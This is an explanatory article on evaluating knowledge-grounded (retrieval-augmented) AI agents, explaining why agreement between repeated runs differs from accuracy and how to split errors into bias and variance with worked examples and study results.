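# Telling steadier answers from more accurate ones when testing agents that use a knowledge base

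## What a knowledge base can change in an agent's answers

A knowledge-grounded agent is a language model system that retrieves text from an external store, called a knowledge base, and includes it in the model's input. Researchers usually call this technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The knowledge base might be a company's manuals, a hospital's guidelines, a copy of Wikipedia, or a table of facts maintained by hand. Developers add one because its text can be newer or more specialised than the model's training data, and because it reduces made-up answers. Without retrieval, a model answers closed-book, from its training alone.

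An agent with a knowledge base often gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly, where the model alone would give several. One explanation is that the agent is now right more often, since correct answers to a question tend to match. Another is that it repeats the same source in every run, including any errors. Agreement between runs looks the same in both cases. Researchers have proposed several test designs to tell them apart, but disagree on which one a tester needs.

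### From question to answer

The agent turns the question into a search query. A retriever compares the query with the documents in the knowledge base, either by matching keywords or by converting the query and documents into lists of numbers (embeddings) and picking the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. Software copies the best few documents, or passages from them, into the model's input beside the question, and the model generates an answer from both. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) divides the process into preprocessing, retrieval, packing and generation, so that a tester can trace a wrong answer to the stage that produced it. For instance, the search may have missed the right document, or the packing step may have cut the sentence the model needed. A false statement in the knowledge base is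 harder to trace, because it can make the answer wrong even when every stage works as designed.

Many agents search more than once. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) used an agent with three tools, which let it search for document titles matching a query, retrieve a document's full text, and end the run with an answer. The questions came from HotpotQA, a collection where each answer depends on facts from more than one paragraph. For each question, the agent could search ten paragraphs, two with the necessary facts and eight distractors. Runs took four to five steps on average, and what the agent found at one step affected what it looked for at the next.

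### Why two runs differ

A run is one complete attempt by the agent at one question. Repeated runs use the same question and settings, but they can still differ, most obviously because of sampling. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it produces a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so in theory every run should be the same.

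In practice, a model set to temperature zero does not always give the same answer to the same question. In an experiment reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero to tell it about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. They differed because the server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change the token the model picks when two are nearly tied. When the company used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

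The texts in that experiment first diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so a tester would record a disagreement when comparing strings but not when comparing answers. Anyone measuring variation therefore has to decide beforehand which wordings count as the same answer. Rounding can also change more than the phrasing. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the effect is worst in reasoning models, where a small difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and eventually change the accuracy score.

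When the knowledge base and the query stay the same, the model gets the same documents. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) ran each query five times against an unchanged collection, with random seeds fixed, and every search method they tried returned the same documents in the same order. After they added about 1,980 documents to an index of about 7,920, roughly a fifth of each query's top 50 dropped out, while the documents that stayed kept their order. Changing the embedding model had a larger effect, as any two of the three models they compared agreed on only about half of the top 50.

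But an agent writes its own queries, and these can differ from run to run. Mehta ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions at temperature 0.7, 8,000 runs in all, and counted between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model. Runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions with Llama 3.1 70B, and on 4% to 6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that call tools, with 60% of first divergences coming in the first two steps. In that study, ambiguous instructions lowered consistency more than the choice of model did.

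A configuration detail can hide variation between runs. Gemini 3 Pro at first produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of Mehta's runs, but the service was not fully applying the temperature setting. After Mehta changed a second sampling parameter, the model averaged 3.2 distinct sequences.

The wording of the question is another source of variation. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini produced a distinct text in about 24% of runs when the prompt was repeated exactly and in 57% when the prompt was altered. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 9% and 27%. Strictly, a reworded question is a new question, not a repeated run, so Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat the two separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They count variation between identical runs under consistency, and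 failures on a rephrased request ("end my plan" for "cancel my subscription") under robustness.

### Trueness and precision

Accuracy is the share of an agent's answers that are true. This can differ from the share that match a tester's answer key, because answer keys contain mistakes. Output variance is how much the agent's answers to the same question differ between runs. Bias is the systematic error that remains after a tester averages the runs or takes a vote among them. A consistent error is a wrong answer that the agent repeats in all or nearly all runs.

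*When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) describes a knowledge-grounded system that was asked which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the retriever returned documents about Ramesses II, the pharaoh of a neighbouring temple, and the system answered "Ramesses II" five times out of five. This could happen even if everything in the knowledge base were true.

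Laboratories have long faced the same problem with their instruments, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines terms for it in its standard 5725. The first part, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), defines trueness as the closeness between the average of a large number of results and the true value, and precision as the closeness of the results to one another. A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams heavy every time is precise but lacks trueness. If its readings instead scattered widely but evenly around the right weight, it would have trueness without precision. Trueness is measured as bias. ISO uses "accuracy" to cover both trueness and precision, although the word once covered only what the standard now calls trueness.

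The standard has to be adapted for agents. ISO limits it to results on a continuous scale, but an agent's answers may be names such as "Seti I" and "Ramesses II", which can't be averaged. For these answers, the most common answer across runs replaces the mean, and there is more than one way to turn that into a formula. The standard also uses an accepted reference value in practice, because nobody has direct access to the true value. For an agent, the reference is the answer key, so the accuracy of any bias estimate depends on the accuracy of the key.

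The ISO standard also distinguishes repeatability conditions, where every factor that influences the result stays constant and a method's results vary least, from reproducibility conditions, where some or all of those factors change and the results vary most. Ten runs with one wording, one set of settings and one frozen knowledge base come close to repeatability conditions, so ten matching answers do not show that the agent would give the same answer after an update to the documents.

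### One hundred questions, ten runs each

In an invented example, a tester runs an agent ten times on each of 100 questions, all with two possible answers. Without a knowledge base, the agent is right in seven of the ten runs on every question. With one, it is right in all ten runs on 70 questions and wrong in all ten on the other 30. Its accuracy is 70% in both cases, but with the knowledge base it gives the same answer to a question every time.

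| | Closed-book | With the knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in 1,000 runs | 700 | 700 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Pairs of runs that disagree, per question | 21 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Questions with a consistent error | 0 | 30 |
| Questions right after a vote over the ten runs | 100 | 70 |

The knowledge base has raised accuracy from 70% to 100% on 70 of the questions and lowered it from 70% to 0% on the other 30, so overall accuracy is still 70%. Runs no longer disagree. Someone who asks the closed-book agent a question twice to be safe gets conflicting answers nearly half the time, which is at least a warning. The knowledge-grounded agent gives consistent answers, even on the 30 questions it always gets wrong.

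Taking the majority answer over ten runs corrects the closed-book agent on every question, because its errors are all variance and the right answer wins seven to three. Voting doesn't help the knowledge-grounded agent, because its errors are all bias. When it gets a question wrong, it gives the same wrong answer in all ten runs. More runs would not correct these errors; only a better document or a better search would.

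Real agents make both kinds of error, and in Mehta's results some are closer to the second agent than the first. Taking the majority answer of three runs added between 0.1 and 2 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. If each run had an independent 70% chance of being right on a two-choice question, the same vote would add about eight points. Mehta attributes the small gain to early wrong steps that commit the agent to a wrong path, making its errors systematic. But all of the agents used retrieval, and there were no closed-book runs for comparison, so the figures don't show how much of the systematic error came from the documents.

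The same study provides some evidence that variation can change without affecting accuracy. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the number of distinct action sequences per question from 1.0 to 2.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 1.0 to 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while accuracy stayed at 75% and 85%, respectively. The test used 20 questions with five runs each, and it measured variation in the agents' actions, which can differ even when their answers agree. The result also doesn't hold for every model. GPT-4o, which Mehta tested on a different set of questions, was nine points more accurate at temperature zero. Reducing variation sometimes does improve accuracy, so testers have to check each case.

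Whether the knowledge base has made the agent in the example more reliable depends on what "reliable" means. In psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological tests, reliability means repeatability. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe it as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement. In the classical theory they set out, a test-taker's "true score" is just the average over those replications, which may not reflect what the examiner wanted to measure. They write that bias can damage a test's validity but does not affect its reliability, and that any variance due to bias that enters a reliability coefficient should raise it. By this standard the agent has improved greatly, because it repeats its answers perfectly on all 100 questions.

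Engineers define reliability differently. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it in its entry *reliability* (2015) as the "ability to perform as required, without failure", over a stated time and under stated conditions. NIST, the US standards institute, uses nearly the same words for AI systems in its AI Risk Management Framework. If the requirement is a true answer, the agent fails 300 times in 1,000 runs with or without the knowledge base, so the knowledge base has not made it more reliable.

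Both senses can appear in a single study. Rabanser and colleagues take their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering, and divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Under their measure of outcome consistency, an agent that fails a task on every run gets the same full score as one that always succeeds. They do this to measure reliability separately from capability, but a higher consistency score can therefore reflect more consistent errors.

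Researchers disagree about how to test agents that use a knowledge base. Some treat steadier answers as evidence of reliability in themselves, arguing that runs that agree are right more often than runs that don't. Others hold that agreement means little until a tester has split the error into bias and variance, using an answer key whose mistakes don't come from the knowledge base. A third group wants testers to plant known falsehoods in the knowledge base, so that they can trace the source of any that turn up in the answers. A fourth group argues that tests should use the mistakes and outdated facts found in real knowledge bases, because invented falsehoods differ from them.

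## The view that steadier answers are evidence of reliability

Someone using an agent rarely has an answer key, but can always ask the same question again. If runs that agree tend to be right, repeating a question is an easy way to decide whether to trust the answer. Researchers who hold this view have measurements to support it. They also argue that repeatability is valuable in itself, and that developers can measure it and train for it.

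### Variation as a warning

The clearest figures come from Mehta's HotpotQA experiment. Its first version, published in February 2026, covers 3,000 runs in which Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each attempted 100 hard questions ten times at temperature 0.7. Accuracy was 80–92%, depending on the model, on questions where the ten runs produced one or two distinct action sequences, and 25–60% where they produced six or more.

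The gap was 55 points for GPT-4o and 42 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their inconsistent groups had only ten and nine questions. Llama's groups were more even (25 consistent, 29 inconsistent), and its gap of 32 points is statistically significant. Its runs also tended to be longer on questions where they varied more. On the ten questions with at least nine different sequences of steps, Llama averaged 7.8 steps and was right 43% of the time. Where all ten runs took the same steps, it averaged 3.4 steps and was right 86% of the time. Mehta reads the long runs as a sign that the agent was backtracking and unsure.

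Difficulty might explain all of this, since a hard question could make an agent both vary its behaviour and fail. Mehta examined this in the revised, 8,000-run version of the study, which classed a question as inconsistent if it produced four or more sequences. Accuracy was again much higher on consistent questions (82–87%) than on inconsistent ones (41–65%). Mehta then adjusted for difficulty, measured as the share of correct runs across all four models. More varied behaviour still went with lower accuracy in three of the models, but the relationship disappeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate of the four.

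Agreement between runs is a useful but far from perfect way to flag wrong answers. Given one question that an agent got right and one that it got wrong, Mehta's consistency measures identified the wrong one 62–78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Keeping only the questions on which runs agreed raised accuracy to 87–88% but left 38–46% of questions unanswered.

Such filters don't remove consistent errors. Depending on the model, the agent's steps were consistent but its majority answer was wrong on 5.5–10% of questions. On the 36 hardest questions, Mehta found 61 cases where a model behaved consistently, and its answer was marked wrong in 52 of them. About 30% of the 52 were grading mistakes, such as rejecting "Pasek and Paul" because the answer key had "Pasek & Paul". Under more lenient grading, consistent behaviour was associated with higher accuracy even on the hard questions,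 but most of the 52 were real errors.

The idea that agreement marks a right answer predates these agents. It comes from self-consistency voting, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed for reasoning problems. The model generates many chains of reasoning for one problem, and the software keeps the most common final answer. This method depends on mistakes leading to different wrong answers. Suppose a model gets a sum right in 40% of attempts, and its mistakes produce six different wrong answers, each in 10% of attempts. Any single attempt is more likely to be wrong than right, but over enough attempts the right answer wins the vote. If every mistake led to the same wrong answer, that answer would appear in 60% of attempts and win instead.

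According to *Reevaluating Self-Consistency Scaling in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), this kind of voting brought substantial gains when models' outputs varied a lot, but taking many samples now adds little for the computation it requires. In Mehta's revised study, a vote over ten runs raised accuracy by 4.4 points for Llama, whose behaviour varied most, but lowered it by 0.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro, whose behaviour varied second most. An agent's steps can therefore vary a good deal even when its errors don't differ enough between runs for a vote to help.

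### Repeatability as a requirement

Another argument is that steadiness has value whether or not agreement predicts correctness. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that gets the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice. Customers in identical circumstances then get different treatment, which can damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims. Varying action sequences also make it harder to audit whether an agent followed the rules. Costs can vary too. In another of their examples, an agent uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on an identical request.

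Regulators already require repeatability in other fields, such as aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to execute deterministically. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could set minimum consistency and safety scores for an agent before moving it from a pilot to production, much as an aircraft system needs certification before it enters service. They also argue that, of two equally accurate agents, the one that always fails on the same tasks is easier to manage, because developers can debug those tasks or put guardrails around them. That is a fair point, but developers first have to identify those tasks, and they can't do that from repeated runs alone.

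Rabanser and colleagues drew on safety-engineering practice to define twelve reliability metrics: four for consistency, three each for robustness and predictability, and two for safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

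Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low in every model, meaning that agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, improved noticeably. Most models handled simulated faults such as timeouts well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions.

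Rabanser and colleagues treat consistency as separate from accuracy. They discuss Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and a tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. The researchers say tests of predictability would have caught the problem, because the chatbot was confident and wrong. A consistency test might have missed it, since a chatbot that gave every customer the same bad advice would have scored well.

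One of their results is also a reason not to use steadiness to compare agents. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Mehta's correlation is between questions put to the same agent, and it doesn't apply straightforwardly to comparisons between agents. In the February study, Llama was less consistent than GPT-4o, averaging 4.2 action sequences per question to GPT-4o's 2.4, but it was more accurate, at 77% to 74%. The same problem arises when a tester adds a knowledge base and finds steadier answers, because the versions with and without it are two different agents.

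### Measuring and training consistency

Some researchers want consistency reported next to every accuracy score. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) propose using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), a statistic long used in psychometrics and medicine. It is the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between questions rather than between runs of the same question. An ICC near 1 means that an agent nearly always passes some questions and nearly always fails the others. Mustahsan and colleagues argue that a developer deciding whether to replace one agent with another in a larger system should trust an accuracy gain only if ICC rises too.

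They ran most agents 64 times on each question, using all 165 GAIA questions and 50 from FRAMES, a benchmark where the agent has to combine facts from several documents.

| Questions | Agent | Accuracy | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, level 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o with web search | 22.7% | 0.561 |
| | GPT-5 with web search | 62.3% | 0.774 |
| GAIA, level 2 | GPT-4o with web search | 23.2% | 0.662 |
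| | GPT-5 with web search | 54.2% | 0.745 |
| GAIA, level 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o with web search | 6.6% | 0.304 |
| | GPT-5 with web search | 44.2% | 0.629 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o, no search | 38.2% | 0.712 |
| | GPT-4o with web search | 63.5% | 0.735 |
| | GPT-5 with web search | 77.3% | 0.496 |

On GAIA, GPT-5 was ahead on both accuracy and ICC at every level, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that its higher accuracy reflects real capability rather than lucky sampling. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was the most accurate agent they tested but had the lowest ICC. By their rule, a developer should distrust its 14-point lead over GPT-4o there, even though running each question 64 times had already removed most of the luck of sampling. ICC also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty for a given agent, so a low value can't be attributed to erratic behaviour alone.

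The comparison closest to a test of a knowledge base is GPT-4o with and without search. With search, accuracy was 25 points higher and steadiness, as measured by ICC, was almost unchanged. The worry about knowledge bases is the reverse, that they make answers steadier without making them more accurate, but either result is a problem for anyone using one measure as a stand-in for the other. Mustahsan and colleagues themselves note that better prompts or tools could raise consistency without changing accuracy.

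Lowering the temperature is the simplest way to make an agent steadier, but in Mehta's tests it didn't reliably improve accuracy. Llama's 5.4-point accuracy gain in the February version disappeared in the revised version.

A more ambitious approach is to train the model to answer consistently. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, introduces Con-RAG, which trains for consistency across rewordings of a question rather than across repeated runs. A language model writes six paraphrases of each question, and the system retrieves documents for each one separately from a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The model being trained then writes four answers to each paraphrase. An answer earns more reward the more its wording overlaps with answers to the other paraphrases, and training makes highly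 rewarded answers more likely. The researchers added a second reward for matching the answer key when answers were short and factual, but rewarded only this overlap when answers were long.

The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B before and after training. Accuracy is the share of answers that exactly match the answer key in the first four question sets, and the share that another model judged correct in the last two. To measure agreement, a model compared pairs of answers to different paraphrases of the same question. Agreement is the share of pairs it judged consistent.

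| Question set | Rewarded for | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | agreement and accuracy | 56% → 77% | 77.8% → 91.3% |
| HotpotQA | agreement and accuracy | 37% → 45% | 62.5% → 73.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | agreement and accuracy | 28% → 39% | 65.5% → 77.8% |
| MuSiQue | agreement and accuracy | 8% → 23% | 48.2% → 72.3% |
| ELI5 | agreement only | 74% → 78% | 62.8% → 72.7% |
| Natural Questions | agreement only | 61% → 59% | 53.2% → 59.3% |

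Agreement rose on every set. Accuracy rose on the four sets where the researchers rewarded it. On the two where they didn't, it rose on one and fell on the other. They also trained a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on TriviaQA with the agreement reward alone. Its exact matches rose from 42% to 51.5%, but the share of answers containing the right words anywhere rose only from 58% to 59%. Most of the gain in exact matches therefore seems to have come from stating answers in the expected form, which makes it weaker support for the view that agreement brings accuracy.

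On MuSiQue, consistency and accuracy diverged widely even though accuracy was part of the reward. After training, 72% of answer pairs agreed but only 23% of answers matched the key, so most of the agreement must have been between wrong answers. The researchers acknowledge that "consistency is not correctness" and that a consistently wrong system may appear more authoritative. They still argue that being consistently wrong is better than being inconsistently wrong, because contradictory answers are less predictable. That may hold for a company planning around known faults, but a user loses the warning that contradictory answers give.

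Studies of knowledge-grounded agents often report gains in accuracy and stability together. In *Build AI Assistants using Large Language Models and Agents*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 100 true/false questions from a university biomechanics course, with and without passages from a textbook. Each model answered each question three times, and stability was the share of questions with three identical answers. The researchers report that retrieval improved both accuracy and stability in all three models. Qwen-2.5 was the most stable, at 97% with retrieval, up from at most 88% without it.

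Even before retrieval, this model was much more stable than accurate, with best closed-book figures of 88% stability and 67% accuracy. If both figures describe the same runs, Qwen-2.5 gave the same wrong answer three times on between 25 and 29 of the 100 questions. At 97% stability, only three questions still had mixed answers, so the model made nearly all of its remaining mistakes every time. Yan and colleagues may well be right that the textbook made the model more accurate, but they can't establish that from the 97% stability figure.

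### Where the agreement comes from

These studies differ in what they did with the knowledge base. Self-consistency voting was first tested on reasoning problems, without a knowledge base. Mehta and Con-RAG's developers kept the knowledge base fixed. Rabanser and colleagues changed the format of data and tools, for example by renaming fields or rewriting dates, but did not change the facts. Yan and colleagues compared models with and without a knowledge base, and Mustahsan and colleagues did the same for GPT-4o, using web search as the knowledge base. None of the studies changed a true statement to a false one to see whether the agents would still agree.

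This view assumes, as Con-RAG's developers state, that correct answers recur across different phrasings and documents more often than made-up ones do. This is reasonable when runs make their mistakes independently, because the truth is then the main thing they have in common. But runs that use the same knowledge base also have its contents in common. In Mehta's experiment, the ten paragraphs the agent could search always included those with the necessary facts, so runs that relied on the same paragraph had a good chance of relying on a correct one. Consistent runs might be much less accurate if that paragraph were wrong.

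The Con-RAG study also isolated the effect of shared documents in a test run before any training. Llama 3.1 8B received the same documents for every paraphrase of a question, whereas normally each paraphrase retrieves its own. Agreement rose by 9 to 22 points across the six question sets, but accuracy changed by between −3 and +4 points and fell on three of the six.

Steadier answers are evidence of accuracy only if runs agree because the agent has the right answer, whether from its training or from a correct document. If runs agree only because the agent read the same page each time, their agreement is no better evidence than the page itself.

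## The view that error must be split into bias and variance

Other researchers start with an agent's errors rather than how often its runs agree. They compare many runs with an answer key and divide the error on each question into variance, which averaging or voting over the runs removes, and the bias that remains. Accuracy depends on both. A knowledge base that makes answers steadier has reduced the variance, but it may have reduced, increased or not changed the bias.

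### Numerical answers

The split is simplest when answers are numbers and the score is the squared error. Suppose a bridge opened in 1950, and four runs of an agent give 1938, 1942, 1948 and 1952. The errors are −12, −8, −2 and +2 years, and the average of their squares is 54. The average answer is 1945, five years too early, so the squared bias is 25. The four answers lie 7, 3, 3 and 7 years from their own average, so the variance is 29. The squared bias and the variance add up to the average squared error of 54.

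The sum works for any set of answers. Write t for the true value, y for the answer in one run and m for the average answer. The error y − t is the sum of y − m and m − t, so its square is

(y − t)² = (y − m)² + 2(y − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average over the runs. The difference m − t is the same in every run, and y − m averages to zero because m is the average of the answers, so the middle term disappears:

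average squared error = variance + squared bias

Textbooks often add a third term, noise, for cases where the true value itself varies. Noise is zero for a question with one fixed answer. Textbooks also usually average over many models, each trained on a different sample of data, whereas someone testing an agent averages over repeated runs of the same agent.

Under this scoring, lower variance always means lower error if the bias stays the same. If the agent gave 1945 every time, its average squared error would fall from 54 to 25, even though it would never give the right year.

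### Right-or-wrong scoring

Most tests of knowledge-grounded agents mark each answer right or wrong. Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One and Squared Loss*, proposed a definition of bias and variance that covers both this scoring and squared error, and worked out its consequences in a longer article, *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*. The definition uses a central answer, the one that differs least from all the agent's answers under the scoring rule. This is the mean for squared error and the most common answer for right-or-wrong scoring. Under right-or-wrong scoring, the bias on a question is 0 if the most common answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, and the variance is the share of runs that give any other answer.

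On a question with two possible answers, variance increases error when the usual answer is right and reduces it when the usual answer is wrong. In the first case, every run that departs from the usual answer is wrong, so the error equals the variance. In the second, every such run is right, so the error is 1 minus the variance.

When an agent answers a two-choice question correctly in 30% of runs, its bias is 1, its variance is 0.3 and its error is 0.7. If it instead gives its most common answer in every run, the variance falls to 0 and the error rises to 1. On a question that it answers correctly in 70% of runs, the variance is also 0.3, but the same change reduces the error from 0.3 to 0. Someone who sees only how often the runs agree can't tell these questions apart.

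When a question has more than two possible answers, departing from a usual answer that is wrong helps only if the new answer is right. Suppose an agent names Ramesses II in six runs out of ten, the correct Seti I in one, and other pharaohs in three. The variance is 0.4, but only one of the four departures is right, so the error is 0.9. Domingos concludes that tolerance for variance falls as the number of possible answers grows. It also follows that on open questions, which have many possible wrong answers, an agent that starts giving the same wrong answer every time often loses little accuracy, so a tester who looks only at accuracy may hardly notice the change.

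Over a whole set of two-choice questions, the average error is the average bias, plus the variance on questions where the usual answer is right, minus the variance on questions where it is wrong. An agent that is right in 60% of runs on each of 80 questions and in 40% of runs on each of another 20 has an accuracy of 56%. If a knowledge base made it give its usual answer every time, accuracy would rise to 80%. Anyone who asks once would benefit, but the knowledge base would not have corrected any usual answers, and a majority vote over enough closed-book runs would achieve the same accuracy. If the 80 and 20 were swapped, the same change would lower accuracy from 44% to 20%.

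Many statisticians find it odd that variance sometimes reduces error. In an earlier decomposition, by Kong and Dietterich, variance could even be negative. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* (Kohavi and Wolpert, 1996) proposes one that avoids this, based on squared differences between the distribution of answers and the truth. On a two-choice question that the agent gets right with probability p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). These add up to the error rate, 1 − p, so variance never lowers the total. The drawback is that the bias is no longer zero when the agent's usual answer is right.

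In the earlier example of 100 questions, the closed-book agent answered each question correctly in 70% of runs, while the knowledge-grounded agent was always right on 70 questions and always wrong on the other 30. The two decompositions divide the same error differently.

| | Closed-book | With the knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Domingos: bias | 0 | 0.30 |
| Domingos: variance | 0.30 | 0 |
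| Kohavi and Wolpert: squared bias | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Kohavi and Wolpert: variance | 0.21 | 0 |

Under either definition, the knowledge base removed all the variance and increased the bias by the same amount. But a tester has to state which definition a figure comes from, since a bias of 0 and a squared bias of 0.09 can describe the same runs.

### Voting and temperature zero

A vote removes variance and leaves bias, so a tester can find out which dominates by changing the number of runs in the vote. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, used this idea to study why models answer a question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. The model might lack the fact in the other language, so that its usual answer there is different. Or it might have the fact but be less sure of it, so that its answers scatter around the same usual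 answer. They show mathematically that reducing the scatter drives agreement between the languages towards zero if the model lacks the fact, and raises agreement if the model is only less sure.

They tested five closed-book models on questions from Wikipedia pages that exist in only one language, and on multiple-choice questions that mix languages. They collected ten responses to each question in each language. As they averaged more responses, the gap between the languages shrank steadily, and they estimate that 90–95% of the examples had no bias, meaning no difference from the answer in the original language. A model that usually gave the same wrong date in Hindi and Hebrew would count as unbiased, so the figure doesn't show that 90–95% of the models' usual answers were correct.

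To test a knowledge base this way, a tester would compare the votes with an answer key. The table gives the chance that a vote is right on two-choice questions when runs are independent.

| Runs in the vote | Right in 70% of single runs | Right in 30% of single runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |

If accuracy rises as more runs vote, that suggests variance around right answers. If it stays flat, the agent may be making consistent errors, or gains on some questions may be cancelling losses on others. An equal mix of the two kinds of question in the table would give 50% accuracy however many runs voted, so checking each question separately is useful.

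A vote also removes only the errors that differ between runs. If the query and the documents stay fixed, a search that returns the wrong page does so every time, and the resulting errors count as bias. If the tester rewords the question for each run and some wordings find a better page, part of the same error becomes variance. Piratla and colleagues tried something similar by putting five translations of a question into one prompt. The share of cases that Gemini 2.5 Flash got right in both languages rose from 40.2% to 45.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 23.7% to 35.7%. Bias figures are therefore comparable only between tests that vary the same things.

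Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variance with less computation, but it can add bias. Piratla and colleagues give two examples from Gemini. One question asked when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was established (correct answer 1992), and the other asked when Lake Fucino in Italy was declared drained (correct answer 1878). For Kreeda Bharti, the answers averaged 1991.7 with a spread of 8.4 years at the default temperature, but were always 1986 at temperature zero. For the lake, they averaged 1875 with a spread of 5 years at temperature one, but were always 1870 at temperature zero. Treating each spread as a standard deviation gives the following split.

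| Question | Temperature | Squared bias | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreeda Bharti | default | 0.1 | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| | zero | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Lake Fucino | one | 9 | 25 | 34 |
| | zero | 64 | 0 | 64 |

Bias went up on both questions, while total error halved on one and nearly doubled on the other. Two examples can't show how often this happens, but the effect led Piratla and colleagues to use votes instead of a low temperature in their experiments.

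This happens because the most probable next token may not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose a model has three possible openings, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The 40% opening always leads to a wrong date, and the other two always lead to the right one. At a normal temperature, the model is right in 60% of runs, and a majority vote would give the right date. At temperature zero, it always takes the 40% opening and is always wrong. Piratla and colleagues suspect a related cause. They think that always choosing the top token produces unusual text, and that the model then performs worse on it.

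### Estimating bias from a few runs

The definitions so far assume that the tester knows an agent's long-run behaviour. In practice there are K runs, perhaps five or ten, and their average differs by chance from the long-run average. If the runs are independent, the variance of that average is the variance of a single run divided by K. The obvious estimate of squared bias, which is the squared distance between the average of the K runs and the true value, is therefore too high:

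expected naive estimate = squared bias + variance/K

This can make a steadier agent look less biased than a more variable one when their biases are equal. Suppose a closed-book agent has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 30, and a knowledge base reduces the variance to 0 but leaves the squared bias at 4. With three runs each, the naive estimates of squared bias would average 14 without the knowledge base and 4 with it. A tester would conclude that the knowledge base had removed most of the bias, when it had only stopped the answers from varying.

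The remedy is to estimate variance/K and subtract it from the measured squared bias. In the bridge example, K is 4 and the squared distances from the average answer add up to 116. Dividing by K − 1 gives a variance estimate of 38.7. (Dividing by K, as above, gives the variance of these four runs but underestimates the long-run variance.) Dividing 38.7 by 4 gives 9.7, so the corrected squared bias is 25 − 9.7 = 15.3.

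The tester can also estimate the squared bias without the subtraction, by dividing the runs into two halves and multiplying their average errors. Chance errors in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so they cancel in the long run, leaving the squared bias. In the bridge example, the errors in the first two runs average −10 and those in the last two average 0, so the product is 0. The other two ways of pairing the runs give 25 and 21. A single split gives a noisy estimate, but the average over all three is 15.3, which equals the corrected figure.

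Counting pairs of runs gives estimates of Kohavi and Wolpert's squared bias and variance for two-choice questions scored right or wrong. The squared bias estimate is the share of pairs in which both runs are wrong, and the variance estimate is half the share of pairs that disagree. If seven of ten runs are right, both runs are wrong in 3 of the 45 pairs, which gives a squared bias of 0.067. The runs disagree in 21 of the 45 pairs, which gives a variance of 0.233. The two add up to the error rate of 0.3. The earlier figures of 0.09 and 0.21 apply if the agent's true long-run accuracy is 70%.

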